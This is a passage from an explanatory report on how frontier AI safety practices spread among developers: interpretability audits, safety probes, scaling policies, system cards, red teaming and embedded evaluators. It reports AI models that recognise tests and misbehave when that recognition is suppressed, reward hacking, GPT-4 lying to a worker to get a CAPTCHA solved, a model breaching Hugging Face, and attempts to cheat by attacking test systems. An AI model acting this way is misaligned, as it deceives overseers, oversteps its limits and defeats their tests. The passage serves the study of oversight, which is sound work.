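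|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2023 | Audit of a model's internals before release, September 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | April 2024 | Probes that check Gemini users' prompts, January 2026 |
| OpenAI | June 2024 | Agreement for Goodfire to analyse models during training, November 2026 |

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* called Anthropic's audit of the model the first such investigation of a frontier language model, as far as the company knew. Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared an early post-training version with the final one, using invented scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave. Features linked to fake or fictional content were among those that had grown most.

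The model may have behaved well because it recognised the scenarios as tests. In one set of 100 scenarios, it wrote more than 80% of the time that it was being tested, and it never misbehaved. The researchers then suppressed features and other patterns linked to recognising tests, by pushing the activations in the opposite direction at every token. With some of these suppressed, the model misbehaved in up to 8–9% of scenarios, for example by deleting incriminating files. Suppressing ten randomly chosen features caused no misbehaviour.

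Anyone reading only the model's answers would have recorded a perfect score. But the results also suggest that the model had improved, because the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11% of the time with nothing suppressed. On a test involving financial crime, suppression caused no misbehaviour. The experiment can't fully separate recognising a test from behaving well, because a suppressed pattern might have represented some of both. Anthropic thought this unlikely because the patterns didn't refer to good or bad behaviour.

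Anthropic later used the tools to examine training as well. According to *Section 4b*, a set of unofficial notes on the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an automated system sampled training transcripts and looked for features linked to deception, distress and reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating). In one training task Anthropic described, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature that researchers had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as it did so. The researchers worried that rewarding such a workaround could teach the model to ignore other restrictions.

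The same system card shows that features are hard to use as controls. Strongly amplifying a feature for unsafe and risky code made the model more likely to refuse, rather than making it take more risks. The researchers also struggled to trace changes in behaviour during training to particular features, and sometimes learned more by searching the training data for key phrases.

By September 2026 these checks were a regular part of the company's release process. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a section on the model's internals in its assessment of how reliable the alignment tests were. But the checks haven't answered every question the first audit raised. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic used interpretability tools to score transcripts and found that recognising a test seemed to shape something the model did in 43% of them, up from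 35% for Mythos 5.1. Another critic of the company's reporting, cheema (2026), objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

### Probes in Gemini

Google has used probes on its customers' prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research that informed this use. The researchers found that ordinary probes did badly on long prompts. If a harmful request takes up 20 tokens that each score 5, and every other token scores 0, the average is 2.5 in a 40-token prompt but 0.01 in a 10,000-token document. A probe that averages the scores will therefore miss the request in the long document. The researchers designed probes that use the highest-scoring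 tokens or short passages instead.

The best probes made about as few errors as a language model judging the same prompts, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. The researchers then combined the two, accepting the probe's score when it was clearly high or low and using the language model otherwise. This combination used the language model for about 8% of prompts and made fewer errors than either method alone, though the margin was uncertain. Another combination made fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

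Kramár and colleagues found that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They compared their designs with a probe for long texts that Anthropic researchers developed in 2025, and offered their experience as a case study for other frontier developers. Anthropic described a similar screening system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* the same month, and each company published enough for others to copy its approach.

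### OpenAI turns to an outside firm

OpenAI continued its own research after 2024. In June 2025 its researchers used a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o to investigate why training a model to give bad advice on one subject could make it misbehave on others. They found a feature representing a villainous type of character, and it strongly affected the misbehaviour. This was an experiment on a specially trained version of the model, not a pre-release safety check.

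In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents caused security breaches inside and outside the company, and staff struggled to understand why. During this period its leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Anthropic was an investor in Goodfire, and Goodfire's staff included Nick Cammarata, who had worked with Olah on the original circuits research at OpenAI. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

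Goodfire turned down the acquisition but agreed to work inside OpenAI as one of four outside assessors, under an arrangement OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November 2026. Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked more like contract work than independent assessment, but welcomed the extra help. The arrangement shows how a specialist supplier can carry methods between rivals, even when one of them is its investor. In September, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) had described probes that detect reward hacking, and OpenAI could now draw on that experience.

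### Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers

Axios reported in September 2026 that every frontier lab had a team trying to work out what its own AI was doing. That would include Meta and SpaceXAI, but the article named only Anthropic and Google DeepMind as examples of interpretability work, and a company with such a team may not use its tools before releasing a model. In October 2025 researchers at Meta and the University of Edinburgh published a method for detecting reasoning errors from a Llama model's internal computations, but this doesn't show that Meta uses the method routinely.

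Outsiders can study open-weight models without the developer's help. Academics at Fudan University in Shanghai released sparse autoencoders for one of Meta's Llama models in October 2024, and Goodfire released some for DeepSeek's R1 in April 2025. These projects don't show what Meta or DeepSeek does internally. Alibaba, Z.ai and SpaceXAI could run probes on their own computers without customers noticing, so the lack of an announcement would be weak evidence that they don't.

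## How did scaling policies spread, and how have they changed?

Scaling policies are public, so their spread is easier to date than the spread of probes. Most use if-then commitments, in which a company promises stronger safeguards if its models gain abilities they don't have yet.

### One threshold, step by step

Anthropic's policy in 2025 had a threshold called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The rule worked like this:

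1. Anthropic tested its new models for the ability. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), it measured how much the model helped novices and how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen.
2. If the tests showed that the model was below the threshold, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2).
3. If not, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 safeguards, including filters on dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.
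4. If it could not put those safeguards in place in time, it had to pause development and release.

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, as a precaution, when it could no longer rule out that a new model had reached the CBRN-3 threshold. A promise to add safeguards at a threshold requires little of a company until one of its models gets close, which helps explain why so many rivals were willing to make one.

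### From a nonprofit's idea to twelve policies

The idea of scaling policies came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, which proposed them in 2023 under its former name, ARC Evals. Anthropic published the first one on 19 September 2023, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and credited METR with inspiring it. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

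Anthropic's (2026) review of its policy counted this spread as a success for the race to the top. The dates are consistent with Anthropic having influenced OpenAI, but OpenAI may have had other reasons. On 26 October 2023, five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said that it was already developing its framework. AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023) describes that statement as an update for Britain's upcoming AI safety summit, reporting progress on voluntary commitments OpenAI had made in July. For the same summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended "responsible capability scaling", in which developers set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards at each one and prepare to pause if the safeguards are missing. A government was therefore asking OpenAI for roughly what Anthropic had published. Anthropic probably made the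 idea easier to adopt by showing that a leading company would commit to it, but it was not the only influence.

Governments had a clearer effect on the companies that followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and four more joined later. Google DeepMind published its framework days before the Seoul meeting. In the month of the Paris summit, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs, and xAI released a draft. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies, but six companies that had promised one, including Mistral and Z.ai, had still not published one.

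### What rivals copied and what they changed

METR compared the twelve policies and identified nine common elements.

| Element | Policies that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of released models | 12 |
| Some form of internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A plan for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights from theft | 11 |
| Thresholds of dangerous capability | 9 |
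| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The if-then rule spread less widely than the practices around it. Of the twelve companies' published policies, three had no capability thresholds and four had no conditions for halting development. The table records only whether a policy mentions an element, so a vague sentence counts as much as a detailed plan.

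Companies that did copy the thresholds often reworded them, as their definitions for biological and chemical weapons show.

| Developer | Whom the model would have to help | How the developer measures the help |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background | A significant increase in their ability to make or obtain and use a weapon |
| OpenAI | Novices with relevant basic training | Against unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 |
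| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | Extra expected harm in reference scenarios, against a world without generative AI |
| Microsoft | People with medium skill, such as a science education | A meaningful increase in their ability to make a known weapon |
| Meta | People with low or moderate skill | Whether the model uniquely enables one of its listed scenarios |

These differences could lead companies to opposite conclusions about the same model. If a new model helped novices about as much as a rival's model that anyone can download, OpenAI would still count all of that help, because its baseline is 2021. Meta could conclude that the model did not "uniquely" enable anything, because novices could use the rival's instead.

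Rivals also added useful things that Anthropic's policy lacked. OpenAI set up a standing group to review safety evidence and advise its leaders. Google DeepMind added thresholds for harmful manipulation and for models that might work against their developers. Meta described the ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Amazon described its security measures in detail, including its encryption standards. Naver, a South Korean company, promised to test again every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. NVIDIA promised regular safety drills.

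### How much good practice has spread

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, tried to measure how much of this good practice each company had adopted. Its study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment, with firm wording such as "we will" scoring higher than "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

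The researchers also scored an imaginary company that copied the best answer to each criterion from the twelve policies. For example, if Company A scored 75% and 25% on two criteria and Company B scored 10% and 50%, their averages would be 50% and 30%, but a company that copied the best answer to each would average 62.5%. Across all 65 criteria, the imaginary company scored 54%.

A typical company's shortfall therefore has two parts. The median company is 36 points below the 54% it could reach by copying commitments its peers had already published. The remaining 46 points are for things that no company had committed to. The first gap, which measures how incompletely good practice has spread, was widest in risk governance, at 55 points, and narrowest in risk analysis, at 22. The second gap includes some practices that are already routine in other industries, so it is not purely a lack of invention.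 For example, NVIDIA scored highest for having a central department that coordinates risk management, at 50%, and no other company scored above 25%.

Even Anthropic could have gained 20 points by copying others. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five that the study treated as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) scored highest. This is evidence that a group of companies can produce better ideas than its leader alone. SaferAI suggests it could also be that companies with weaker models feel free to promise more because they are less likely to have to keep their promises.

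The study has several limits:

- It graded documents and not conduct, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly, and a careless one with a well-written policy would score well.
- It checked whether a commitment was there, not whether it was any good. A company could earn marks for a threshold set too high to catch anything.
- The scores depend on judgement, and choosing the highest of twelve imprecise scores tends to pick out overestimates. The 54% is therefore probably somewhat too high.
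- SaferAI had helped to write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third.
- Other graders disagree about the order. SaferAI put Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than the policies, scored Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%.

The scores also describe a moment. SaferAI graded the version of Anthropic's policy from May 2025, which Anthropic has since replaced.

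### Rules that depend on rivals

A competitor clause makes a scaling policy's safeguards depend on what rivals do. Anthropic wrote the first one. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how the company widened it.

| Date | Developer | What the clause allows or requires |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | It may loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe |
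| October 2024 | Anthropic | It may lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones, but must then press the US government to act |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | It may consider how much risk a release adds to the risk from competitors' models |
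| February 2026 | Anthropic | It adopts some stronger safeguards only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead, and tries to match rivals' better ones |

The argument for such clauses is that a company that holds back alone falls behind without making the world much safer. Under its own clause, OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce any adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

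Developers' standards could all slip together. Suppose that a total risk of 10 units would be intolerable and that one careless release has raised the total to 8. Four other developers then weaken their safeguards, each adding 1 unit. Each can truthfully say that it added little, but the total is now 12. SaferAI warned of this kind of collective weakening.

Companies weakened their policies in other ways too. OpenAI's April 2025 revision cut four risk levels to two and stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. It also dropped a programme, promised in 2023, to look for new kinds of risk. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision removed a numerical definition of how much an AI would have to speed up AI research to cross a threshold, and replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". xAI's draft had set numerical limits for dangerous capabilities,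 but the final policy of August 2025 left them out. A month earlier, the company had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits on cyberattack tests. SaferAI's researchers pointed out that a company might simplify a document while improving its practice. They objected mainly to the lack of published reasons, without which outsiders can't tell whether a company changed its policy because it had learned something or because it had given up a commitment.

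### Anthropic drops the implied pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3 of its policy and published three reasons for the changes. The new version removed language describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

The first was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the uncertain results did not persuade them.

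Second, governments had moved slowly and were more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, Anthropic thought it could not meet the higher levels alone. It cited RAND's finding that security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model's weights is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

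The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The ASL-3 protections are in the first group. Protection against theft by powerful states has moved to the second and is now a recommendation. Anthropic also changed its next threshold for automated AI research from a model that could fully replace an entry-level researcher to a model that can compress two years of AI progress into one year. Reaching the old threshold would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

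In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models and explaining why it is going ahead. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and grades its own progress. If it has strong evidence that a competitor uses more effective safeguards, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is similar. This commitment makes the race to the top part of the policy, but only for safeguards that Anthropic can see. Rivals keep most of their security measures secret, so the commitment will probably do more to spread filters and testing methods than protection against theft.

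Williams and Freund at first viewed version 3 rather negatively, but became more positive as they studied it. They thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worried that rivals would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and the 2024 clause already gave it a way out. They preferred an honest policy to a strict one that the company would not follow, though they criticised Anthropic for letting people believe the old promise was binding. They also noted that the company would largely assess its own work, and that it should lobby harder for regulation if collective action is really the problem. Their worry about rivals is reasonable, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added competitor clauses before version 3, so it can't have prompted those.

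Others judged the change more harshly. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the February decision as a reason. They also accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning others about it. Max Tegmark, Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl signed, and the organisers reported in their newsletter that the statement had gathered more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The two sides disagree about how much the old promise mattered. If Anthropic would never have paused, dropping the promise removed only an illusion. But breaking a public promise would have embarrassed the company, which may have made its leaders more cautious even if they never intended to pause.

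Anthropic says the old policy's ASL-3 standard led it to develop its classifiers for blocking dangerous content. It has kept revising the policy, which by 8 July 2026 had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). That version still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### When the law requires a policy

California, New York and the European Union have turned the voluntary practice into a legal one. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. The code requires them to give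 their framework to the EU's AI Office and to include measurable risk levels in it, at least one of which their model has not yet reached.

The idea behind these laws went from a nonprofit's proposal to a binding rule in about two years. The laws also partly solve the adoption problem, because the companies they cover can't decline to publish. But California lets each developer choose its own thresholds, so a company that promises more risks more fines. SaferAI's researchers add that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

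Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded with a second document. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices beyond what the law requires. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. Keeping the documents separate lets a company experiment with stricter rules without rewriting a legal document, but it may also mean that the stricter promises are the hardest for a regulator to enforce.

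### OpenAI rewrites its rules

OpenAI's policy had its first serious test in the summer of 2026. On 7 August the company announced in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the highest level of its framework, called Critical, for cyberattacks. A model meets that definition if it can do either of two things without a person's help:

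- find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal

The tests took several more weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra used two previously unknown flaws while solving it. Working with experts, Astra also built an attack that took control of a computer when a browser opened a file. On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold.

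The framework requires stronger safeguards at that level even while a model is in development. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. It refused 91.5% of attempts to get around its limits, compared with 59% for the company's previous model. In another test, researchers gave models very hard tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding systems. The previous model tried to in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, restricted its most advanced cyber abilities to approved testers, and concluded that the remaining risk was low enough for release.

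Here a scaling policy visibly slowed a leading developer, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier company had previously committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risks. The case is still imperfect evidence that such policies work, because OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged its own safeguards. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure because in July another of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

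That breach exposed a weakness of if-then rules, which protect people only if the company knows what its model can do. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On 18 August OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new monitoring, which is compulsory for reinforcement learning and tests in which the most capable models use tools. Probes check every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models, one of the largest safety overheads any developer has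 disclosed.

According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI denied it.

By the autumn, OpenAI wanted evidence of safety before training continued, as well as before release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argued that developers should have to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run. It wants these documents to become safety cases, structured arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous.

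OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, extends this to a model's whole life cycle. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), describes its three stages. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating the model from the internet and monitoring it, because the company doesn't yet trust alignment training alone to prevent harm. Once employees begin using the model in their work, it can access the company's code and messages, so the model's own good behaviour, filters and monitoring matter more. After public release, OpenAI also investigates suspicious users. A model must pass a safety review before entering each new stage, and OpenAI says it may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

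Under its original policy, Anthropic checked whether a model had crossed a threshold and added safeguards if it had. OpenAI now applies some safeguards to every frontier model from the start of training, which makes a mistaken test less dangerous. OpenAI's own staff still run the reviews, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

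## How did public safety reports and outside testing spread?

Under a scaling policy, the developer judges its own models. Outsiders can check its judgement only if it publishes its evidence or lets someone else examine the models. Both practices are older than scaling policies. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to combine them by letting outside assessors work inside their companies and publish, within limits, what they find.

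### From model cards to system cards

In October 2018 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven co-authors, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a short document called a model card with each model. The card would list the model's intended uses and report its accuracy separately for different groups of people. One example card covered a Google tool that scores how toxic a comment is. It showed that an early version did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay", a weakness that a single average score would have hidden.

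OpenAI published a model card for GPT-2 in November 2019, 13 months after model cards were proposed. Meta included one with its OPT language model in May 2022.

Meta seems to have used the term "system card" first. In February 2022 it published one explaining how several models together rank posts on Instagram. OpenAI borrowed the term two months later for a document about its image generator DALL·E 2. This document covered how people might misuse the generator, what outside testers had found and which safeguards OpenAI had added. Developers now use the term in OpenAI's sense.

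The GPT-4 system card of March 2023 drew on tests by more than 50 outside experts. Anthropic published a comparable document for Claude 2 in July 2023, though it called these reports model cards until February 2025. Google DeepMind published its safety results in technical reports and model cards, and added a separate report on its Frontier Safety Framework when it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. xAI published a model card for Grok 4 in August 2025, a month after releasing the model, and at least one other company has also reported late.

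### Risk reports

A system card describes one model around the time of its release. It includes little about models that only the developer's staff use, or about whether the company's own monitoring would catch a model that misbehaved. Anthropic's risk reports, which its revised scaling policy requires, cover the danger from all its models together.

The series grew out of a 2025 pilot report on the risk that Anthropic's models would sabotage the company's work. METR (2025) reviewed drafts with and without redactions, and obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions, and METR judged Anthropic's redactions justified on balance.

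Later reviews found more serious faults. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the February report alone. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version of the report. Anthropic also revised its separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 while METR (2026) was reviewing it.

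No rival appears to have started a comparable series, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) does something similar for several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, and gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than it had in earlier outside evaluations.

### Attacking a model on purpose

Red teaming, a term from military exercises, means testing a system by trying to make it fail. Facebook researchers used a version of it in 2019, when they paid people to write offensive messages that a filter would miss and then trained the filter on those messages.

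In February 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind automated attacks on a chatbot by having one language model write hundreds of thousands of test questions and using a classifier to flag offensive replies. They found tens of thousands, and the chatbot sometimes gave out real people's phone numbers as its own. In August 2022, Anthropic published the results of attacks written by people, along with 38,961 of their attempts for other researchers to study. Models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew larger, but models with simpler safeguards did not.

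The two methods complement each other. A model can try far more questions than people can, but it tends to repeat itself. People come up with stranger attacks. Perez later moved to Anthropic, which went on to use both methods.

OpenAI was using outside red teamers by April 2022, so it could not have got the idea from Anthropic's paper. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, promised the White House to have their models tested internally and externally before release. Red teaming went from a research paper to a public promise by most of the leading American developers in 17 months.

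### Outside testers from 2023 to 2025

ARC Evals, which later became METR, tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude before their release. It wanted to know whether a model with some money and internet access could copy itself to new computers, earn more money and avoid being shut down. Researchers gave the models tools, let them choose their next steps and helped where the tools fell short. The models failed at most of the important steps, but GPT-4 did persuade a worker on a freelancing site to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight.

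OpenAI published that episode in the GPT-4 system card. But the testers had not seen the final model and could not do further training to bring out hidden abilities. METR later said it had no official role overseeing the companies and had lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

Access improved over the next two years. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside groups had tested early versions and release candidates of its o3 model. The testers included METR, Apollo Research (a nonprofit that studies deception by AI), Pattern Labs and the American and British governments' AI institutes. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), some testers of GPT-5 could use versions without safeguards or read the model's private reasoning. OpenAI also had outsiders review its own tests of its open-weight gpt-oss models before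 release, and their comments changed how it estimated what a malicious user could train the models to do.

OpenAI also published extracts from its contracts with testers. Testers needed written approval before publishing, and OpenAI treated anything they learned from an unreleased model as its confidential information. The company said it reviewed their work only for confidentiality and accuracy, and never made payment depend on the results. Even so, it could have blocked an unwelcome finding under those terms, and a reader who saw only favourable reports could not tell whether there had been others.

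### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They published their results on 27 August. Anthropic's reason for comparing findings, quoted by VentureBeat, applies the discovery argument for rivalry to testing: "no single research team can explore the full space" of useful tests.

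According to an unofficial summary, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Anthropic found no extreme misalignment in any model. OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than comparable Claude models to help with harmful requests. Every model except o3 flattered users to some degree.

OpenAI's tests showed different weaknesses. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy, so they rarely made things up. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and were wrong more often. The Claude models were also easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini.

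Each company therefore published evidence that a rival's model did better than its own in some respect, which makes the results more credible than a comparison in a product announcement. The exercise was limited because each side had designed its own tests, perhaps with its own models' behavior in mind, and because OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the results came out.

The co-operation was fragile. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reported that Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude soon after the tests. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, said the events were unrelated. Researchers at both companies wanted to continue, but neither company appears to have published a second round. Some cross-testing continues without an agreement because anyone can run Petri, the automated auditor Anthropic released in October 2025,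 on a rival's public model. These tests have to use the version customers get, with its safeguards on.

### Evaluators move inside

All these tests examined finished or nearly finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gave three reasons why that was no longer enough. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before release. Much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't see by questioning the model. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo argued that no test of the final version could have caught the OpenAI model's breach of Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

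On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared the evaluators' role to that of the supervisors regulators place in some banks. According to Mowshowitz, Sam Altman responded that day by promising the same for OpenAI.

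Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had started. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire. The adoption lag was 65 days, compared with 17 months for Meta's safety framework. No other method in the public record has spread between rivals as fast.

The figure depends on the start date used. Apollo wrote at the end of September that it had been working towards becoming an embedded evaluator for a couple of months, so the idea was already circulating. METR had also begun an unusually deep assessment of Anthropic on 12 August. Still, a direct public reply from one chief executive to another is better evidence of influence than most of the cases so far, where two similar papers came out months apart.

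### How the arrangements differ

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, with ongoing access promised | Six people for four months | On-site staff for six weeks |
| What they can examine | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Training, tests and internal use of models, within an agreed scope | OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave after post-training |
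| Who decides what to publish | METR, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo, which may also describe the limits on its work | Transluce, which plans to report to both OpenAI and the public |
| What the company can hold back | Information in categories set in advance, though Anthropic decides what falls into them | Confidential information, and OpenAI can ask for a delay | The same as for Apollo |

The details of Anthropic's arrangement come from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The details for OpenAI come from OpenAI, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

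OpenAI's version is narrower. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had chosen four credible assessors and given them worthwhile work, but had not met Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a later agreement with the White House and didn't mention the pledge. He hoped the pilot would lead to fuller access.

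OpenAI's narrower pilots may have the advantage of a clear focus. Apollo will examine whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. It will look for this behaviour in training, tests and internal use, and assess whether anyone reading the model's reasoning would notice it. A broad right of access is less useful if six people have to decide where to look in a company with thousands of staff.

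### What the evaluators could tell the public

In its first large assessment under its new level of access, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because Anthropic's scaling policy has a threshold for AI that can compress two years of progress into one. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said the speed-up was not yet a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) pointed out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a higher figure considered plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

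METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, which readers could not have worked out from the public report.

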